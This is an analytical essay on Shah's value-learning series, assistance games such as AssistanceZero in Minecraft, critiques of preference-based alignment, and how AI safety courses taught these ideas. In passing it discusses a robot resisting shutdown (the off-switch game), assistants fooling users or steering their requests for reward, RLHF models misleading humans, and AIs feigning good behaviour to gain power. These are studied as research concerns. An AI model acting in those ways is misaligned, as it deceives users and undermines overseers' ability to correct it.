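Here E means the average over everything uncertain, and γ is the discount factor. The assistant can score well only by helping with a goal it has to infer. Fern and colleagues described this idea in 2014, before the series, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Russell values the uncertainty because it gives an AI a reason to defer to people. The off-switch game, which Rohin Shah summarised in his newsletter issue on Russell's book, isolates this effect. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let a woman decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if she always decides correctly,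 because she switches the robot off whenever the plan is bad.

Suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, in a way the robot cannot predict. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan should wait only if she errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Whether the robot lets itself be switched off therefore depends on its estimate of how often people make mistakes, which is a mistake model.

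Ryan Carey, whose paper Shah covered in the same issue, showed that the benefit can disappear if the robot has false beliefs about the human's reward function. He argued that a shutdown button is a last resort and should not depend on those beliefs being right. Russell responds to such worries by proposing that a robot never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, and that it consider more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might need too much computation. It also helps only if the error shows up in the data, which it would not in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the smoker.

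Shah had argued against building AI around a learned utility function, but in 2020 he was the lead author of a paper defending the assistance framework, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, with Russell among his co-authors. As he explained on TalkRL, the paper compares two designs. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on the estimate. In assistance, a single system does both, so it can plan to learn more later.

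In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. If all three are equally likely, a robot that has to decide what she wants before acting will choose the right one a third of the time. An assistive robot can make the crust, which is the same for all three, and ask her about the filling when she gets home.

An assistive robot also asks more useful questions. A robot that aims only to estimate Alice's reward function might ask where she would hide if Martians invaded, because her answer is part of that function. An assistive robot would leave that question until Martians affected its plans, which it considers unlikely. It can also help while it is still learning. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch the whole process and help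 next time.

The two designs are equivalent if all communication happens before any action, so these benefits come entirely from mixing communication and action. They concern how an AI uses evidence about what people want, but the AI still needs an assumption about how Alice's behaviour depends on θ, and the benefits would not protect her if that assumption were false. Shah also noted that the paper describes ideal agents without explaining how to build them.

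### Testing an assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on small problems, typically with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and an assistant helps without seeing which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person is following. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

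An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. It wasn't given the plan, so most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting to collect the points itself.

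Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next move, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated person, the PPO assistant built none of the house and AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. The simulated person needed 158 actions with AssistanceZero's help and 200 alone.

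To train an assistant this way, researchers need a simulated person who behaves like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of people, some based on only 18 recordings of five people. The two built to maximise reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's moves badly and were far too efficient, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes when people finished 25 per cent. Models that imitated people predicted their moves well but accumulated small errors, and the best of them finished only 41 per cent in ten minutes, when people finished 80. Adding some planning to imitation made predictions slightly less accurate but raised completion to about 75 per cent, and this combination produced the best assistants.

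The table compares AssistanceZero with two simpler ways of training an assistant, each tested with the combined model over many houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

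Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that assistance games could improve on RLHF, but they did not test this against a full RLHF assistant because they thought raters would struggle to judge single moves out of context.

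AssistanceZero is an impressive example of narrow value learning, but the experiment also sidesteps the main problem in the series. In training, the researchers knew every plan and could correct the network when it guessed wrong. Real users saw the plan as a transparent blueprint over the building site, so their assigned goal was clear. The 2019 experiment on learning biases had a similar advantage because it gave one of its algorithms tasks with known rewards. A system can use such labels to learn how people depart from their goals, but nobody has them for a person's values as a whole.

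Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. Developers would collect task descriptions, then have one model play a user with one of these tasks and a second model assess whether the assistant completed it. The second model would still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the user. If the task was to write a program, hidden tests could replace the second model, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. This is a promising response to the problem of evaluators who see too little, but it would not help if the task description left out something the user cared about.

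### Values without a fixed answer

Other writers doubted that there is a fixed set of values to learn. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), a forum post that links to Shah's essay, argues that values depend heavily on context. People generally think it is fine to leave a party early, but probably not their sister's bachelorette party. However much an AI has learned, it might overlook some feature of a new situation that changes the right answer.

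The post looks at ways to choose well without a right answer to aim for. One comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who treat many joint decisions as conventions. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says 1, but no one can tell whether their units are the same size. Narens and Skyrms start from how each of them compares the stakes. For Alice, the comparison is

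a₀ = (u(A_max) − u(A_min)) / (u(B_max) − u(B_min))

where u is her own scale, A_max and A_min are her best and worst outcomes, and B_max and B_min are what she takes Bob's to be. If she thinks the cookie makes a difference of 6 to her and 3 to him, a₀ is 2. Bob has a comparison of his own, and Narens and Skyrms model how the two could come to agree. The resulting decision is a convention, and might easily have been different. The post suggests that an AI could predict the convention and act on it.

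This avoids the need for a true utility function, but it brings back Christiano's original problem. People can settle into a convention because of a mistake or because one of them is pushier. In one version of the story, Bob grabs the cookie before Alice can object. An AI that only predicts what people will settle on cannot tell good settlements from bad ones.

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* calls ambitious value learning a "paradigm" that has begun to define the values an AI should have. Shah's series had used the term, which came from Christiano, for something researchers should probably not aim for. The post reflects the series' argument about mistakes less well than its terminology. It describes IRL as assuming that people's behaviour perfectly reveals their values, and a reader had to point out that IRL normally includes an error model, such as Boltzmann rationality.

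### Rejecting preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know the argument well. They cite Christiano and Steinhardt for the danger of leaving an important bias out of a model, Armstrong and Mindermann for the difficulty of ruling out that people are anti-rational, and Shah for the point that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. They cite the Christiano and Steinhardt essays as Alignment Forum posts, so they apparently used the copies that Shah had introduced, but they cite Christiano's own website for the distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning. These citations are much stronger evidence of influence than the RLHF papers provide, and they fit Zhi-Xuan's earlier use of Shah's newsletter.

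The series asked whether anyone could find the utility function behind a person's behaviour, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object mainly because they doubt that such a function exists. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk poverty and a country without political freedom where her life would be secure. Because political freedom and security have no common scale, she may neither prefer one country nor be indifferent between them, and no utility function can represent that.

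Shah had answered a version of this objection in the comments on his first essay. He suggested replacing "true utility function" with a utility function for the best possible sequence of actions. Such a function exists as long as someone could in principle rank all the sequences. A commenter replied that this was just as obscure, because "best" already depends on values nobody has defined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also reject the ranking, since some of the sequences may not be comparable.

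Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security. Next she weighs the standards against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and then she decides. An AI would need to learn the standards as well as the choices. The researchers think language models may help because these models appear to pick up how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest", but they doubt that the models reason reliably enough on their own.

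To account for people's mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource rationality, the idea that many biases are sensible ways of using limited time and mental effort. If planning takes a lot of effort, for instance, it can make sense to act out of habit. This gives researchers a principle for predicting biases they haven't listed, and a reason to give more weight to choices people make after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may also avoid the problem with simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It does exclude anti-rational people, but only by assuming that people are trying to get what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires. This assumption is more plausible than perfect rationality, but it may not cover people in denial, whose long reflection can lead them to the same wrong choice.

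Like Shah, they accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks. People shopping for groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade cost against quality. Problems arise when a developer combines many narrow tasks. For example, an assistant's reward might depend on the user's current request, with 9 points for drafting a letter but only 4 for completing a tax form. If the assistant adds up its rewards over all requests, it gains 5 points whenever it persuades someone to ask for a letter instead of a completed tax form.

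To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should have preferences only between outcomes that involve the same sequence of requests. It would try to draft letters and complete tax forms well, but would have no preference about which task people requested. The proposal adapts Thornley's idea for an AI that has no preference about when people shut it down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

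A more general assistant would also have to deal with people whose values change. An AI could allow for people learning more about what they want, but sometimes a person comes to value different things, and neither set of values is better informed. If the AI served the person's current preferences, it could have a reason to change them. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should aim to meet standards that the people affected would negotiate for its role, such as the standards of a good assistant. Shah's essay on following human norms had recommended something similar, but they do not cite it, and they credit the idea of standards for social roles to other philosophers.

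### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*The Specification Trap* (2025) directs the same criticism at assistance games. It credits them with representing uncertainty better than other approaches and with producing systems that defer to correction. But assistance games still assume that a person has a utility function, even if the AI is unsure which one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the paper argues that she may not have one, because some of her values may be impossible to compare. It adds that a reward function inferred from people's current behaviour may stop applying once an AI has changed their environment.

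Research on assistance games has continued without settling this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a human and an assistant, each acting separately, can learn to work together almost as well as possible, measured against a fixed fraction of the total reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned. The methods supply both the human's strategy and the assistant's, so the results are about how well people could cooperate with an AI if they followed a good procedure, while the series was concerned with people who don't follow one.

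*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) looks for strategies that a robot can compute quickly enough to use while helping someone. It builds on earlier work in which the human chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets them that way. In the series' terms, this would be another assumption about people. Milli and Dragan had found that a robot can do worse when it assumes people are teaching it, even if they have been asked to teach.

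One approach that does address human error asks people to judge one another's values. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk on work that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman published in 2024, describes a "moral graph". Participants say which values they think apply in a situation, and which of two values is wiser there. The graph records each value as a point and links two points when participants broadly agree that one is wiser. Developers could then train an AI on the values that people regard as wisest, rather than on an average of everyone's. People's judgements about which of their values to keep and which to outgrow supply some of the labels that Christiano said were missing from a record of behaviour. The approach assumes that people recognise wisdom better than they practise it. Shah had found a similar assumption in Dai's proposal to trust what people say about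 how they want their lives to go.

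## How courses and field overviews presented the argument

People who argued about human values on the Alignment Forum had mostly read one another's posts, but newcomers to the field usually encountered the argument through a reading group or course, where an organiser had chosen a few essays and described each in a sentence or two. They might therefore learn that ambitious value learning is hard without learning that Shah thought it was probably the wrong aim.

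### The first readers

The Cambridge reading group of February 2019 covered only the introduction and part one, so its members read about the problems with ambitious value learning but not about Shah's alternatives. Garriga Alonso partly made up for this in his announcement by explaining that if you think of an AI as pursuing long-term goals, giving it all of human values to maximise is almost the only solution, and that Shah was challenging this framing. Like Shah, he was cautious, writing only that researchers "may need to step out of" that framing.

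Garriga Alonso described the agenda as an attempt to "learn (or write down)" human values. This is broader than Shah's definition, which covered only learning them from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not an obstacle to writing the values down by hand, although that is hard for other reasons.

Shah promoted the series himself. He gave an overview of the whole field in an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, and the accompanying notes list the series first among 18 recommended or mentioned readings. His session with the AI Safety Reading Group that May, announced by CHAI, covered value learning and his other CHAI work.

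The moderator who promoted Shah's closing essay on the forum had long wanted to do so, and hoped it would encourage more people to try the rest of the series. Readers who stopped at that essay would have got the conclusions with little of the evidence. It has no worked example like Alice's nine days of procrastination. Its verdict is fairly mild, though. Shah says that the remaining ways to rescue ambitious value learning "look quite difficult to me".

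### Which essays the courses assigned

From 2021, many newcomers took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week online course run by an effective altruism group in Cambridge. One cohort that year had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. He had started writing summaries for Shah's newsletter in autumn 2018, when the series was announced there, so he almost certainly knew the essays.

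The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is someone's adaptation of an early syllabus. It is undated but links to a podcast episode from February 2021. For the week on goals, it lists *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, an essay from part two of the series, as required reading and Shah's essay on coherence arguments as optional. For the week on learning from humans, the optional readings include Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* and Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, but not Christiano's essay on goal inference.

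The list links to the series' copy of the essay on coherence arguments, but to Christiano's own website for his essay. So whoever chose the readings had found the series but did not rely on it for everything. The list also recommends Shah's summaries of two long reports and his newsletter issue on *Human Compatible*. Students who followed it would have read Shah's accounts of other people's work as often as his own arguments.

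If the adaptation is faithful, the early course used the series mainly for its doubts about utility maximisers. The version Ngo advertised for early 2022 introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one of four ways to train an AI on human data. Its overview said that each of the four had weaknesses that kept it from solving the whole alignment problem, but did not mention that IRL depends on a model of human error.

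By late 2022, the week on goals in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* included neither of Shah's essays. It now covered goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded, and the further reading included a 2022 paper on the subject by Shah and colleagues. Christiano's essay on goal inference became a core reading in the week on learning from humans, and Armstrong's essay became further reading there.

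Ngo writes in his summary that inferring human values is probably too hard a problem for the techniques taught that week, such as imitation and RLHF, to solve reliably. He gives this as a reason to study the next week's methods, amplification and debate. Christiano had used the argument in much the same way in his 2018 paper on amplification. Shah had used it as a step towards asking whether an AI needs the right utility function at all, a question Ngo does not raise in his summary.

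The course did make students work on the argument. In one exercise, Ngo asks whether cooperative IRL helps with the problems Christiano describes. In his notes, he suggests that it doesn't help much, and writes that the theoretical case for using either kind of IRL on tasks people cannot evaluate depends on "implausibly accurate models of human (ir)rationality". That phrase summarizes the central point of part one, though Ngo gives no source for it.

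In another exercise, students read Armstrong's essay and then explain why reward learning ever works in practice. A good answer would be that researchers supply the missing assumption themselves, usually noisy rationality, which is often close enough to the truth in a narrow task. This answer would show a better understanding of the theorem than remembering only that learning values is hard.

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of the Cambridge group, then took over the course. In 2023, *Unit 2* had eight core resources on badly specified rewards and on instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with different goals to seek the same means, such as power. One of the eight was Christiano's essay, which came straight after an example of IRL. Steinhardt and Evans's essay was optional, and Armstrong's was not on the list. Students could therefore read the method, the objection and a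 set of examples together.

This arrangement did not last long. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* directs new students to a replacement curriculum for 2024, and the *Template Session Plan* for facilitators shows that BlueDot had separate versions for March and June of that year. In the successor course, *Unit 2* covers what alignment is and lists Christiano's essay among 20 optional resources. RLHF has its own unit, *Unit 3*, whose core readings include the critical survey by Casper and colleagues and the story of the reversed reward at OpenAI. Students who read Christiano's essay would have done so before they reached RLHF, the training method it was most relevant to.

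| Course | Essays from the series | Topic of the week or unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted early syllabus, 2021 or later | *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* | Goals and misalignment | Required |
| | Shah on coherence arguments | Goals and misalignment | Optional |
| | *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* | Learning from humans | Optional |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2022 | Christiano on goal inference | Learning from humans | Core |
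| | Armstrong on assigning values | Learning from humans | Further reading |
| BlueDot, 2023 | Christiano on goal inference | Reward misspecification | Core |
| | Steinhardt and Evans on misspecification | Reward misspecification | Optional |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | *What is ambitious value learning?* | How hard alignment is | Optional |
| BlueDot's successor course | Christiano on goal inference | What alignment is | Optional |

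MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, used the series differently, placing Shah's opening essay under the question "What is alignment?" in a week on how hard alignment is. The three-minute essay mostly defines its subject. The organisers listed it alongside Christiano's definition of alignment, Arbital's broader one, and an optional essay by Christiano on corrigibility. The suggested discussion compared the two definitions.

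The MATS readings on difficulty cover other problems: inner alignment, the possibility that an AI will behave well in training only to gain power later, and how many attempts developers will get. So the series supplied a definition for the week on difficulty, but none of the week's arguments that alignment is difficult. However, the organisers expected participants to have already finished the alignment course, where some may have read Christiano's essay.

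Assigning an essay did not guarantee that summaries of the course would convey its argument. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) aims to condense about 30 hours of reading and discussion into 30 minutes. Reynolds had taken the course in 2021 and facilitated groups in 2022 and 2023. His second week has the same title and the same 80 minutes of material as BlueDot's 2023 unit, so Christiano's essay was very probably among the core readings. Yet he describes IRL as a way to learn a reward function "purely from observations", which the series said was impossible. This is one line in a short summary, not a considered view, and he may well have discussed the difficulty with his group, but it shows how easily a brief explanation of the method can leave out the assumption about human error.

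### What courses taught instead

BlueDot Impact's current *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours and covers RLHF, scalable oversight, interpretability, evaluations and AI control. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022.

None of the three required readings on human feedback in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* comes from the series, although one is about problems with RLHF. The next part of the unit, on further safety techniques, does require a later work by Shah, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the 2025 paper he led at Google DeepMind.

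Part of the explanation may be that researchers changed their minds about which problem was hardest. In a comment on Alignment 201, Ngo's more advanced curriculum, a reader asked why alignment researchers paid so little attention to decades of research on the origins and diversity of human values. Ngo replied that most of the field thought the hardest part was to align an AI robustly with any goal at all. He expected very capable systems to understand human values well, along with many other concepts, and saw the question as how to choose which of those concepts would motivate them.

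The reader was not satisfied, and guessed that aligning an AI with any one human goal was only about 2 per cent of the way to aligning it with everyone's. The reader added that researchers would need to understand human values well themselves to test the AI's understanding, and would need training examples that covered the situations it would meet. Ngo answered that this was how researchers would have approached the problem with older machine learning. He said that systems trained on a large share of everything people write could be expected to infer human values from it, and that there was some preliminary evidence that language models did well at common-sense moral reasoning.

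Ngo's answer addresses a shortage of information, but the series had already assumed unlimited information. A model trained on human writing can learn separate concepts for what people choose, what they say they want, and what they would want after long reflection, and someone has to pick which one the AI acts on. Checking that the AI has adopted the right concept again depends on human judgements that may be mistaken. Christiano's problem therefore remains part of the question Ngo considered hardest. It may be smaller there, because pointing to a concept the model already has could take far fewer examples than teaching it from scratch.

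To explain his position, Ngo distinguished "narrow alignment", meaning an AI that people can control, from "ambitious alignment", meaning one that people could trust to steer the world. He said that researchers concentrated on the narrow kind partly because a narrowly aligned AI could help them with the ambitious kind. This resembles Shah's suggestion that systems with limited knowledge of what people want could speed up progress on everything else. In the series, "narrow" and "ambitious" describe how much of a person's values a system learns. Ngo cited a blog post for his distinction and did not mention the series, so he may not have borrowed the words from it.

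Newer introductions start from what an AI's developers intend. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast includes *What is AI Alignment?*, an article in which Adam Jones says an aligned AI tries to do what its creators intend. This definition is very close to Christiano's, with creators in place of the operator. An article with the same title is the first required reading in the successor course's unit on alignment. A student who starts with this definition has already accepted the alternative Shah recommended and has no particular need for his argument for it.

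Courses can also now teach human error from experiments. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the summer reading group of MAIA, the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It introduces outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective, as a gap between the goals people intend and the ones they specify. The core readings in *Week 2* include a 2024 study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The study is more vivid than the imaginary smoker or the closed café, and it concerns a method that companies use. But the series explains why collecting more judgements from the same people might fail to correct the error, which such an experiment does not.

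*AI Safety 101*, a textbook chapter on reward misspecification, approaches the subject through Goodhart's law. One reader wanted it to explain why alignment researchers had moved from imitation to feedback, and suggested, based on work by Skalse and colleagues, that feedback preserves more of the information in a person's reward function. Christiano's reason was that an imitator also copies people's mistakes. The two reasons are compatible, but the reader's reason assumes that people give feedback in the way the system models, and Christiano was worried about what happens when such an assumption is false.

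### Whether the claim became stronger

A cautious claim can harden as people repeat it, and "hard" could easily have turned into "impossible". The courses show little sign of this.

| Who and when | Wording | What became of the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2018 | "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for" | Probably the wrong one |
| Garriga Alonso, 2019 | "we may need to step out of it" | Perhaps the wrong one |
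| Ngo on Christiano, 2022 | "likely a hard enough problem" to defeat the week's techniques | Not discussed |
| Ngo on Armstrong, 2022 | "this will be difficult" | Not discussed |
| Reynolds, 2023 | IRL learns rewards "purely from observations" | Not discussed |

The word "impossible" came from research papers. Leike and colleagues used it in November 2018, while Shah was still publishing the series, and Skalse and Abate later wrote of impossibility theorems. Both were describing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, for which the word is accurate, but it would not accurately describe the series, which left open the chance that some assumption might be good enough.

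Ngo summarises Armstrong's essay more cautiously than the theorem requires. He says that many combinations of preferences and biases could produce the same behaviour, and that the simplest "is not necessarily the most accurate". This claim is compatible with the critic's view that Occam's razor might be enough, and it does not depend on the conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann were unable to prove.

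Courses and overviews gave less emphasis to the second half of Shah's claim, that ambitious value learning was probably the wrong aim. A student could finish Ngo's week on learning from humans believing that debate and amplification were better ways to achieve that aim.

The ambitious aim reappears as a definition in *Alignment*, a Stanford lecture by Moore and Gottlieb with material from as late as autumn 2025. They give students a series of choices that one person imposes on others, such as releasing a parasite that wipes out a malarial mosquito or launching satellites that fill the night sky with spoilers for the Harry Potter books. Alignment, they say, would mean "giving the right answers to questions like these, for everyone", which is more demanding than learning one person's utility function.

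Moore and Gottlieb do teach that such answers are hard to specify. In one exercise, students try to satisfy a rule such as "make the worst-off as well-off as possible" in a way that produces a terrible result, while their opponents try to repair the rule. The lecturers also ask when people have discovered that they did not really want what they thought they wanted, and whether someone could simply have told them. They treat this as a question of moral philosophy and do not consider whether a machine could tell mistakes from values by watching people.

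Their references include Christiano's definition of alignment and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but none of the eighteen essays. The lecture takes from *Beyond Preferences* the question of whether preferences adequately represent human values. Students could find three of the essays through that paper's references.
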